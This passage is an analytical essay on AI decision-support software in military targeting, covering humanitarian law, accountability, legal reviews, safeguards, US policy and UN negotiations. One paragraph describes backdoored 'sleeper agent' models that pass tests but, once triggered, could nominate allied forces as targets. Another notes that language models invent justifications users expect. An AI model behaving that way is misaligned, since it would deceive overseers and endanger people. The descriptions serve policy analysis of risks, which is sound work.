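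Wood argues that if the drone's predictable mistakes breached the rule of distinction, so would using the bomb, which cannot tell people apart. One objection is that the bomb kills civilians as a side effect, whereas the drone targets them individually. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and only executes a process. With either weapon, the commander aims at the command centre and expects civilians to die.

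Wood's argument is strong against the view that autonomous weapons always violate distinction, but his example depends on there being only two options. If a soldier could confirm each of the drone's shots over a video link without endangering the mission, the duty to minimise harm would favour doing so, and the cleaner might survive. The commander in the example also has a reliable forecast of three to five mistaken killings. In a real building, with unfamiliar clothing, smoke and people running, the drone might make many more. Wood makes his conclusion conditional on reliable weapons and defensible predictions, so the dispute becomes about testing.

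The example also begins after someone has identified the building as a command centre. Suppose decision support software proposed it from an old file, every reviewer approved it, and displaced families now live there. A bomb would kill them all. The drone would find no uniforms and might shoot only people holding something that looked like a weapon. An autonomous weapon could thus limit the harm from a mistake that every reviewer missed, but only if its own target profile was sound. If the army had built that profile from the same faulty data the software used, the drone would repeat the mistake inside the building.

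## Legal judgement and responsibility when software informs an attack

Wood's view that the duty of distinction binds people and not their weapons also applies to decision support. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, says that the people who use a system, not the system, must comply with humanitarian law. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. The ICRC doesn't object to commanders using such tools as long as they support human judgement and don't replace it. It thinks well-designed tools, used carefully, may reduce civilian harm, for instance by tracking where civilians are, recognising the emblem on a hospital or helping staff choose a weapon.

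In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) think people may leave factual and even legal determinations to a machine wherever no rule forbids it, provided they make sure the results meet their own obligations. The ICRC instead insists that a human decide whether something is a lawful target. With today's systems the two positions lead to much the same practice, because Sari and Evans see severe obstacles to automating the hardest judgement, whether civilian harm is excessive.

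Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, take feasible precautions and refrain from disproportionate attacks. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the verification rule likely to be customary law as well, which would bind them.

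### When an output is good enough to act on

Verification means checking both that the intended target is lawful and that the attack will hit that target. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building. Even a careful legal assessment of the intended building could not have protected the people in the embassy.

Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage at which a civilian could become a target. An army first decides which category of people it may lawfully attack, how to sort individuals into that category and which features to look for. It then sorts people and later searches for each person selected. Several of these decisions come before a reviewer sees any name. An army that gives its reviewers plenty of time but has never measured its classifier's errors may therefore have neglected part of its legal duty.

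Where fighters wear no uniform, software has to identify them by combining weak signs, such as frequent changes of phone or address. None of these signs makes a person a lawful target. They are useful only if they correlate strongly enough with the membership or activity that does make someone a lawful target.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this as weighing a precaution's benefits against its drawbacks. Suppose a slower method would remove half the civilians from a list of 1,000 proposed targets. That would be 100 people if the list contained 200 civilians, but only five if it contained ten. The delay could be legally required in the first case and not in the second. Wolf therefore lists measuring the error rate as a separate precaution, since an army that doesn't know the rate can't judge how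 much good other precautions would do.

Sari and Evans examine when a commander may rely on a recommendation, using a fictional case from a British defence toolkit. In the case, a commander orders an urgent strike on software's advice, which rests on flawed data about civilian movements, and many civilians die. If the software reported that no civilians were present, the legal issue is whether the commander did enough to verify that report. The commander must act in good faith on information that was available or that the staff could reasonably have obtained, and must be as certain as the circumstances allow. A headquarters that chooses the time of its attack has to be surer than a patrol returning fire in an ambush.

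To act lawfully, the commander must then either have good reason to believe that the system's own checks met this standard or have staff review the output and the evidence behind it. Other people's testing can help provide that good reason. In both cases, the commander must also consider any other information reasonably available. A commander who acts without such reassurance does "no better than flipping a coin", and Sari and Evans think the attack may then be indiscriminate as well as poorly verified.

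Reviewing every output by hand would slow targeting to human speed and defeat the purpose of the software if reviewers had to redo the whole analysis, but often they don't. In the earlier example of a search for fighters in a town, checking the flagged people against an unrelated source removed nearly all the civilians from the list, and nobody had to look at the other inhabitants again. The check also removed some real fighters, a military disadvantage that a commander may consider when deciding whether such a check is feasible.

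For a planned strike, staff can usually open the original reports, check the date of the newest image and ask someone who knows the area. With fifteen minutes, they may get only a live view of the target. Klaudia Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that, in practice, forces operating at high speed don't have time for additional precautions. The contrast between the headquarters and the ambushed patrol suggests that feasibility should also depend on who caused the hurry and what it gained. If only the minutes left counted, an army could reduce its legal duties by working faster. A mobile launcher may justify a quick decision, but a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow usually doesn't.

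Confidence scores don't settle whether a person should legally be treated as a civilian. The law presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, but Sari and Evans note that nobody has agreed whether a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98 counts as a high level of certainty. Klonowska (2026), in *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners, finds that armed forces struggle to interpret the scores. Some have experimented with preset thresholds so that users reject the system less often.

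Klonowska warns against treating a score as a measure of legal doubt. A score reflects what the model has processed, while legal doubt depends on everything the commander knows or could reasonably find out. A score of 0.95 contradicted by a reliable informant may leave more doubt than a score of 0.7 supported by a photograph of rockets. Preset thresholds can make doubt harder to judge. If the screen marks everything above 0.8 as a weapons store without showing the score, the analyst can't tell a borderline case from a clear one.

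### Whether a number can settle what is excessive

In the other version of the British case, the commander expects some civilian harm and relies on software that underestimates it, so the issue is proportionality. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, argues that numerical outputs can displace the judgement the proportionality rule requires. There is no formula for comparing dead civilians with a destroyed radar, because the two have no common unit. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes how armed forces have nevertheless turned parts of the comparison into numbers.

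Dorsey's main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a limit on expected civilian deaths like the commander's limit of ten in the warehouse case. The value determines who decides on a strike, but staff can come to treat it as determining whether the strike is lawful. She expects AI to strengthen this habit because it produces more estimates, faster, and presents them as optimised results. She also warns of anchoring, in which the first number people see influences their later judgement even after new information supports a different conclusion.

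A longer article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), traces this reliance on numbers back to the Vietnam War. It also stresses that the duty to take precautions applies before and during any assessment of proportionality. Even if the estimate is two deaths, well under the limit, staff must therefore ask whether waiting an hour or using a smaller bomb would spare those two people. If not, the commander must decide whether two deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying these particular rockets, which might be new or rusted and useless. The proportionality rule also counts damage to civilian property, but a casualty estimate omits the loss of the flour that supplies the town's bread.

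Defenders of the software can reply that estimates of civilian harm were numerical long before AI. The ICRC notes that some states already computerise them and that commanders use the result as one source among others. Dorsey agrees that the trend is older than AI, and that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians. The software should then be compared with the less accurate estimates it would replace. Suppose an old census lists two people sleeping near the warehouse, while software using recent images and phone signals finds 14. The estimate now exceeds the commander's limit, so a higher authority has to review the strike. In this case the better estimate leads to more human judgement and may save lives.

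Forecasting harm and weighing it are different tasks, so both sides have a point. Sari and Evans accept that a commander could let a sufficiently reliable machine estimate how many civilians would be affected, and then weigh that harm personally. Dorsey is concerned that the forecast will influence the weighing. An army could test this by giving officers the same file and the same final estimate, after first showing half of them a lower figure and half a higher one. If the two groups approved the strike at different rates, the first figure would have influenced their judgement when it should not have.

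The way software presents an estimate also affects a commander's judgement. An estimate of two deaths may mean that two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a one in ten chance that a family of 20 is at home, since 0.1 × 20 is also 2. In the second case, waiting to see whether the family is there could prevent all the deaths or show that the strike should not go ahead. A commander who sees only the number two can't tell the cases apart. Software that showed the range and the reason for it would let the commander exercise more judgement.

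### Following advice and ignoring it

The legal standard for these decisions is what a reasonable military commander, trained, competent and acting in good faith, would have decided in similar circumstances with the information reasonably available at the time. The outcome alone doesn't determine whether a commander broke the rule. An honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, even if many civilians died. A commander who approved a reckless strike may have broken the rule even if no civilians were harmed.

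In March 2026, Taylor Woodcock defended a doctoral thesis on how AI affects legal reasoning in war. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam, she describes law as a practice in which people give open terms, such as "feasible" and "excessive", their meaning by applying them. A commander can't foresee when an opaque system will make a particular mistake. Woodcock fears that such mistakes may come to count as reasonable for this reason, which would weaken accountability even if the rules stayed the same. She wants commanders to still be able to hesitate, and thinks the speed of AI can prevent this.

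But the total number of errors may be predictable even when nobody can predict which nominations are wrong. If a sample check has shown that 10 percent of nominations are wrong, a commander who approves 100 similar ones without further checks should expect about ten mistaken attacks. Each approval may look reasonable by itself, because the target is 90 percent likely to be genuine. An inquiry that examines one strike at a time can miss what the commander knew about the whole list. Wolf's approach could help avoid this problem because it also applies the duty of verification to the choice of software, features and threshold.

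Klonowska proposes a standard of "reasonable reliance". Commanders would have to question whether relying on the system makes sense in the specific situation, and they would be responsible for managing its uncertainties. Not knowing about a known weakness would then be a poor excuse. This partly answers Woodcock's concern, though a commander reviewing sixty nominations can't study the model behind each one. Somebody would have to give commanders a short, current account of where the system fails, for example in rain or in towns unlike those in its training data.

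The legal risk of ignoring software's advice depends on the kind of advice. Humanitarian law restricts attacks but doesn't require them, so a commander who rejects a proposed target doesn't violate it. Overriding a warning that families have moved into a building is riskier, because the warning is part of the information available to the commander. Wolf cites a committee that reviewed the 1999 NATO bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The committee wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly. By that reasoning, an army that has a good tool for detecting civilians may have to use it.

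A commander would not have to follow the software's warnings every time. If it warns about nine strikes in ten and is usually wrong, a commander with a clear live view of an empty yard may reasonably go ahead. However, pressure inside a headquarters may conflict with the law's priorities, because staff have to explain why they rejected a target nomination, while overriding a warning keeps the operation on schedule.

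Better software could also make the standard stricter. Klonowska notes that AI analysis of an attack's indirect consequences can expand what counts as reasonable in a proportionality assessment. If a staff's software has shown that a hospital's water depends on an electrical substation, a commander who attacks the substation can hardly call the loss of water unforeseeable. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI makes targeting law more mechanical and more objective. That might make some failures easier to prove, but could also draw attention away from harm that the software doesn't measure.

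### Who answers for six dead bakers

Suppose the warehouse case takes place in a war between two states, and the informant lied. The building contains only flour, and the lorries come after dark because the bakers work at night. The strike at three in the morning kills six bakers. Four steps led to the strike.

1. The developer trained the software on depots where night-time traffic did indicate weapons. The manual mentions that nobody tested it in towns where businesses operate at night.
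2. The analyst, who had not read the manual, saw a score of 0.8 and opened a target folder without looking for another explanation.
3. The legal adviser read a machine-written summary that omitted the bakers' working hours, and raised no objection.
4. The commander had two days to decide. The commander asked about the estimated harm but not about the reasons for the score, and approved the strike.

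*AI, war and (in)humanity*, a 2025 post on the ICRC's law blog, states that people are the only accountable agents under humanitarian law. But each of the four involved can blame somebody else, because the developer gave a warning, the analyst expected the lawyer to catch mistakes, the lawyer relied on the summary, and the commander relied on all of them.

Sari and Evans point out that humanitarian law doesn't require the company to make a compliant product, although the company's design choices affect whether users can comply. The analyst may count as someone who planned the attack. The legal adviser only advises the commander, who makes the decision. By Sari and Evans's test, the commander probably violated the duty to verify, since there was time to ask about the lorries and no good reason to trust the score. The attack was therefore probably unlawful, but that doesn't determine who is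 responsible for it or in what way.

An unlawful attack is a war crime only if the commander also had the required state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or, in a war between states, to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Neither crime seems to fit the commander, who believed that the building held rockets and that the strike would harm few people. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, so under its approach a commander who knew that the scores were worthless might be guilty. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough, though national military law may punish it as neglect of duty.

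Under international criminal law, an attack can be unlawful without anyone being criminally responsible for it. This was true before AI, but decision support can make it more likely by dividing the relevant knowledge among more people. For example, a developer may know the software's limits, while local residents may know why lorries are in their town. A court can't combine what several people knew to prove that one of them had the mental state the crime requires.

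The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders guilty if forces under their effective control commit crimes, the commanders knew or should have known, and they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. People often use the term more broadly, to mean that a commander answers for whatever goes wrong. The doctrine doesn't apply to the bakers' case, because the analyst committed no war crime and software can't commit one. It would apply if analysts knowingly nominated civilians to fill a quota and the commander ignored it.

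State responsibility is broader than individual criminal responsibility because it doesn't require anyone to be guilty of a crime. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and Additional Protocol I makes it liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. An inquiry can also consider the failures together, from buying software that nobody had tested for the kind of town where it was used to approving the strike without asking about the software's score. This suits a process in which many people each have some control. Compensation can be hard to obtain, however, because victims' families may have no court that will hear them and the evidence is probably in classified logs.

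Even if state responsibility were perfectly enforced, some deaths would have no remedy. If the army had tested the software thoroughly, consulted people who knew the town and still fallen for a clever deception, it might have broken no rule. Woodcock observes that humanitarian law tolerates a lot of harm. If nobody acted unlawfully, there is strictly no gap in responsibility, but a gap does arise if armies and courts start to treat avoidable software errors as unavoidable accidents.

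### Whether decision support needs a legal review

A legal review before the software entered service might have caught the problem with night-time trade. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This clearly covers a new missile, but it is less clear whether it covers software that ranks buildings on a map.

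Sari and Evans argue that decision support is usually neither a "means" nor a "method" of attack under the rule on precautions, because it isn't designed to injure people directly and a bomb works without it. They compare it to a computer that staff use to prepare briefing slides. But they think software could count as a method of attack if other systems struck the targets it nominated without a human decision in between.

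The ICRC interprets Article 36 more broadly, treating AI that influences how forces use their weapons as part of a method of warfare. It says that reviews must cover decision support that forms part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. It also encourages states to review all decision support systems used in decisions on force or detention, at least as a matter of policy.

The two positions differ most for software that ranks people or buildings for attack. Drawing on reports of Israel's use of such software, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that it does more than assist, because it takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets and can limit people's role in legally significant decisions or even exclude them. If an officer approves every nomination automatically, the intervening decision that matters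 to Sari and Evans is only a formality, and their own exception should arguably apply.

The purpose of a review also supports the ICRC's reading. States conduct reviews to learn in advance whether they can use something lawfully, and software that proposes a thousand targets may affect the lawfulness of attacks more than a new rifle does. Reviewers can assess individual uses of a product instead of the whole product, so a broad reading need not cover every spreadsheet in a headquarters. For example, Maven's inventory of spare parts would not need the same scrutiny as its ranking of targets.

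Keeping a review up to date may be harder than deciding whether one is needed. Klonowska uses the term "techno-legal tinkering" for the continual modification and retraining of AI models, which also shapes legal norms. Company engineers already adjust systems near the front, because training data rarely match a battlefield for long. In her interview with the University of Amsterdam, she says tinkering is necessary, but that armies usually can't test the updated systems adequately and that a small change in the code can have large consequences.

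The ICRC wants a new legal review whenever a modification alters what a system does or what effects it has. If a review takes twelve weeks and engineers update the model every two, the version the lawyers examined will be six updates old by the time they finish. The army could stop updating the software during each review, but that would leave known errors in place. It could instead exempt minor changes, but somebody would have to know beforehand which changes are minor.

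Klonowska argues that tinkering also shifts what commanders consider reasonable. The promise of gradual improvement makes current flaws easier to overlook, so staff get used to a level of uncertainty that nobody explicitly approved. Clear legal requirements would give engineers and commanders a firmer standard. Sari and Evans found few such requirements in Britain's main guidance on military AI, whose section on legal and ethical considerations has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law.

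## Safeguards in military practice and international rules

Where official guidance sets few firm requirements, a headquarters depends on rules it makes for itself. *AI for Military Decision Making*, an April 2025 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders limit where and when staff use decision support, qualify the operators, certify units repeatedly, appoint an officer responsible for AI and document incidents. These measures all concern people and organisations because CSET regards people as the last line of defence against the software's flaws. The brief argues mostly by analogy with safety programmes that armed forces already run. That makes the advice practical, but there seems to be no public comparison of headquarters that follow it with headquarters that don't, which would be stronger evidence.

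### Limits, examinations and certificates

Limits on use guard against distribution shift and against the habit of using chatbots for untested tasks. The commander authorises a tool for a particular time, place and task, and changes or ends the authorisation when conditions change. Similarly, US Navy crews may enable the Phalanx gun's automatic mode only under strict conditions. In the case of the six bakers, a commander could have let the software mark vehicles but not score buildings in towns where businesses operate at night.

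A limit should also cover who reads the output. CSET gives the example of a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. A senior commander shouldn't rely on the same tool, because someone without the officer's background is less likely to notice a missed warning sign or an invented fact.

CSET wants every deployment to be reversible, but achieving this is harder than ordering it. Maven has replaced many older tools, and a commander who withdraws it may have nobody left who can do the work by hand. An exercise with the software switched off would show whether withdrawal is feasible.

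Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that withdrawing a system fielded too early is not a sufficient safeguard, because attackers are legally expected to foresee how their means of attack will behave before they use them. It says developers should determine this away from the battlefield, and warns that data from one war may be poor material for testing a system to be used in another. Engineers find it hard to prove mathematically how a probabilistic system will behave, so they rely on simulations and trials that cover only some situations. Militaries therefore need both testing before a system's first use and a way to stop using it if the tests missed something.

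The first stage can take only a few months. The British government signed the contract for Project ASGARD, a digital targeting system, in January 2025, and the army used a prototype in a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months later. Exercises are a good way to find faults, provided that the next step can be delayed if faults are found.

For operators, CSET recommends classroom teaching followed by practice. Those whose tools support lethal decisions could also take rigorous examinations, after which their commander would formally designate them as qualified. Since training only partly reduced automation bias in Skitka's experiment, an examination should test whether candidates catch wrong outputs while busy, rather than whether they can define the bias. Maven has more than 100,000 users, and a demanding test for the much smaller number who handle targets would be worth more than the easier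 option of qualifying everyone with an hour of slides.

Qualified operators can still work in a unit with bad procedures, so CSET also wants armed forces to certify whole units, and to do so frequently or even continuously. Planting false target folders would make a unit's error rate measurable. In the earlier comparison with autonomous weapons, the software would cause no more wrongful attacks than the weapons only if reviewers passed at most one wrong nomination in ten. To show with 95 percent confidence that it does better than that, a unit would have to reject 29 planted folders in a row. A unit that passes exactly one in ten would do so only 4.7 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). An inspection with three folders is close to useless, because a unit that passes one false folder in five would still reject all three about half the time.

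Even thorough certification can miss sabotage. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but differently when a trigger appears. Once triggered, such a model might propose allied forces as targets. Researchers have produced sleeper agents in experiments, and the hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures. A unit could pass every inspection with such a model, so the army also has to control who can alter the model.

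### Reviews, records and incident reports

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. If each of 1,000 daily nominations needed four 18-minute reviews, the work would take 1,200 hours a day, or 120 people working ten hours each. A headquarters with three reviewers would have to skip required reviews, ignore most of the nominations, or count much shorter reviews as careful.

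A fixed minimum review time is easy to fake, because a reviewer can leave a folder open and do something else. It would be more honest to limit nominations to what the reviewers can handle, which for those three reviewers is 100 a day with one review per case. CSET says that the speed and number of decisions should match the risk and the quality of the process, and warns against assuming that AI always allows a smaller staff.

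A required second source is harder to fake because the reviewer has to name it. It also addresses the risk that several people check the same mistaken summary. But two programs that draw on the same intercepted phone call are only one source, so the form should record each item's original source and date. For an old target file like the one reported in the Minab case, a recent satellite image would have counted as a second source.

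Records let investigators reconstruct a decision. They should include the version of the model, the data it used, the score it produced, the documents the analyst opened, and the name of anyone who overrode a warning. Recordings from the *Vincennes* allowed investigators to compare what the Aegis system displayed with what the crew reported. Logs examined only after an incident can't prevent it, but an outside officer who reviewed a sample every week could spot a unit that had begun to approve everything.

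Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want armed forces to preserve models' written reasoning. This reasoning is worth keeping, but the inputs and the users' actions are better evidence. CSET reports that language models can fabricate justifications that fit what users expect, and that such explanations make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. An investigator who assumed that the written reasoning caused a recommendation could be misled in the same way as the officer who approved it.

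Military units often have officers for weapons safety or test safety, and CSET proposes a similar post for AI. This officer would advise operators, pass on new findings about the software and report incidents to a higher authority. CSET does not mention giving the officer power to suspend a tool. Without that power, an officer whose career depends on the commander may find it hard to delay a target list the commander wants. The reported 90 percent reduction in the American teams that check targets for risks to civilians suggests that such posts are also easy to cut.

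The incident reports would go into a central repository that operators and researchers could search. CSET suggests publishing some of them to help other armed forces avoid the same failure and to make a rival state less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. Incidents involving decision support are hard to recognise. The strike on the bakery store would count as a success if analysts checked only whether the roof was destroyed. Units should therefore also report wrong nominations that reviewers caught, which are far more common and kill no one.

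All these measures begin when a unit receives the software, whereas GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) starts with its development. GC REAIM, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is an expert body that the Dutch foreign ministry set up in 2023. Its members include Michael Horowitz and Kenneth Payne, whose experiments appear above. The commission wants developers and armed forces to build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start and maintain it throughout the system's life. Under that approach, the developer in the bakers' case might have made the software withhold its score in towns with night-time trade, instead of putting a warning in the manual.

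The commission offers three guiding principles, five core recommendations and guidance for each stage of a system's life, and it proposes red lines for AI in nuclear decisions. This breadth is useful to a ministry starting from nothing, but it also makes it easy to adopt the principles and postpone anything that requires money or time. Human Rights Watch makes a related complaint about the international summits on responsible military AI from which the commission emerged. It thinks their abstract language of "responsibility" may obscure obligations states already have.

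### American rules for weapons and for AI

A government can make such safeguards compulsory. The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to the assumption that such software preserves human judgement because it does not itself use force. They would extend the directive to decision support and require one named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target.

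The directive's central standard is also vague. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). DefenseScoop reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the policy. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its reviews have ever stopped a weapon, which makes it hard to predict how the same reviews would affect decision support.

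The Trump administration wants faster adoption of military AI. On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon issued three memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Its aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth how the department would manage the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive.

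According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, forbids its use for unauthorised surveillance, and orders a yearly review of the directive so that autonomous weapons remain under the chain of command. Whether the update protects anyone depends on which barriers the Pentagon considers unnecessary. A duplicate form is unnecessary, but testing in bad weather is needed because Maven's vision models once performed poorly in such conditions.

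In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed draft rules for autonomous weapons and military AI as part of the annual defence bill. Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, give operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee's draft would not do so.

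Some of these rules suit decision support better than others. A record of how software selected a target would help anyone investigating a nomination. A fail-safe that returns a system to manual control makes sense for a drone, but does little for an analyst who has already seen a misleading list. Testing could also become a formality, because the draft assigns testing under realistic conditions to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

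The draft had bipartisan support, though it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for robust rules in the final act. In December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had based on the committee's own bill and the one the House passed in July. Provisions can change in such negotiations, so the June draft is evidence of what the panel would accept but does not establish what the Pentagon must do.

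### What a supplier can forbid

Companies that supply AI models can also set limits. Anthropic lost its place in Pentagon systems because it kept its terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but those terms left decision support largely unrestricted. Claude was part of Maven while the terms were in force, and that use fell outside a ban on full autonomy because a person approved each target. Anthropic's limit on autonomy was much the same as the one in Directive 3000.09, and it left out the same systems.

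Even the prohibited category, "autonomous weapons", is uncertain. According to Just Security, the term has no settled meaning and people routinely confuse it with related terms. A company and an armed force could sign the same clause and disagree about whether it covers a drone that searches for tanks belonging to a formation an officer selected.

The strength of a supplier's terms also depends on its bargaining position. When Google left Project Maven in 2018, Palantir took over as the main contractor. The June 2026 memorandum weakens suppliers further by directing agencies to terminate contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy. Waivers can last no more than a year. It also requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval.

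That last rule is sound because a commander who relies on a model for missile warning can't have a company switch it off during an attack because of a dispute about terms. But the rule could also keep a faulty model in use if the supplier discovers a dangerous error and officials are slow to respond. To handle both situations, a contract could let the supplier warn users immediately but leave the government to decide whether to suspend the system.

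Suppliers might do more good with narrower terms based on what they know about their own products. A clause that forbids using a language model to estimate civilian casualties until it has been tested for that task would address decision support directly. The supplier would still have trouble enforcing the clause, since it may be unable to see how staff use the model on a classified network. Human Rights Watch argues that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights and should examine the effects of their products more closely when they sell to warring parties.

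### Three routes through the United Nations

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons are limited in a similar way to the directive. In 2016 states set up a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its mandate covers only emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons, so it excludes software that suggests a building as a target for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves it very quickly.

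Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states that want to deal with decision support. One is to add it to the existing weapons talks, where diplomats have spent a decade on related problems such as how people supervise complex machines. Diplomats in those talks have mostly stayed neutral about technology, so a mine and a neural network can raise the same issue. Decision support fits poorly there because many worries about it concern AI itself and the personal data it uses. Diplomats would also have to choose between a narrow group of targeting tools and a range of software so wide that the discussion becomes superficial.

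States could instead start a separate process, either in a new forum or as a working group within an existing one. This would leave room to address surveillance, human rights and lessons from AI in medicine or policing. It would also take time and money, and states would first have to settle which systems to include. The two processes might produce conflicting rules. For example, if software passes a recommendation to a munition that searches for its own target, one set of rules might require approval of the recommendation and the other approval of the attack, and a state could comply with whichever was easier.

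The remaining option is to take no specific approach and rely on general discussions of military AI. This is flexible and avoids arguments over categories, but the results would probably be too general to address automation bias or the volume of nominations. Blanchard and Bruun don't choose among the three, though they recommend that states consider a dedicated process. The first option has become less attractive since their report came out in June 2025. The weapons convention works by consensus, and its conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty even on autonomous weapons. Adding a larger and less familiar subject is unlikely to make agreement easier.

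For now, states are closest to the general approach. General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, addressed military AI as a whole and led the Secretary-General to collect views from states and organisations, including the ICRC's submission on legal judgement. The Secretary-General reported in June 2025, and a further resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 that were open to campaigners and other groups as well as governments. These exchanges can identify areas of agreement and shape an agenda, but they can't adopt binding rules. No negotiation dedicated to decision support appears to have followed.

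### A halt, and the case against new rules

Article 36, a campaign group that has long demanded human control over individual attacks, wants states to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets until international rules exist. Guyot and Moyes (2026) set out the group's position in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*. They say the rules should prevent AI from serving as the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, and should require states to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results.

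Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states ensure, among other things, that the speed and scale of operations stay within what users can mentally handle. It also asks states to develop common practices for testing, legal reviews and investigations after attacks. Those practices could be useful even to governments that reject the moratorium.

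The ban's effect depends on what counts as a "basis". In the warehouse case, an army could claim that the informant's report was the basis and that the software only confirmed it. A campaigner could reply that no analyst would have opened a folder without the score. The records described above might settle the question for one strike, but staff need to know beforehand which uses the ban forbids. A clearer version would forbid approving an attack unless the evidence would justify it without the software's output.

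Guyot and Moyes add that people should have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems. Someone in a war zone could hardly exercise this right against the army watching them, so it would be more practical as a duty on phone companies, data brokers and AI developers, which are easier to identify and sue. That duty would do little about data that an army intercepts itself.

States that oppose new rules argue that humanitarian law already applies whatever technology an attacker uses. The United States and Russia have both taken this position in the talks on autonomous weapons. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, such as the political declaration on responsible military AI that it launched in 2023. The legal argument is largely correct. If staff approve an unverified target, the attack may already be unlawful under rules from 1977. Human Rights Watch itself relies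 on those rules when it argues that attackers can't excuse poor checks by pointing to time pressure they created. But the general duty to do what is feasible doesn't specify how many nominations three reviewers may handle.

Verification is a more difficult problem. Inspectors can count missile launchers in satellite images, but they can't tell from a crater whether software proposed the target. A government that stopped using decision support would have to trust its enemy to do the same, and might lose the ability to find a launcher before it fires. This is a stronger argument against a complete halt than against measures that would do little to weaken a military in battle, such as keeping logs, testing reviewers with false target folders and checking old target files before a planned war begins.

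Opponents of a halt also say that decision support can protect civilians. Guyot and Moyes answer that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm seen in actual wars, where they find more attacks and little human evaluation. Their description fits the anonymous officers' accounts of Lavender, but public evidence from other campaigns is too limited to show how many civilian deaths the software caused or prevented. A broadly worded halt could also remove tools that warn staff when a family is in a building. States could avoid that by restricting software that nominates targets and exempting software that can only warn against striking them.

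Governments might also regulate the approval of attacks instead of the technology. They could require every planned attack to be supported by a recent source independent of the original target nomination, whether that nomination came from Maven or from a paper file. Such a rule would avoid the dispute over what counts as AI and would cover the old records that officials reportedly blamed for the strike in Minab. If the duty to verify targets already requires this, as opponents could argue, an explicit rule would add little burden.
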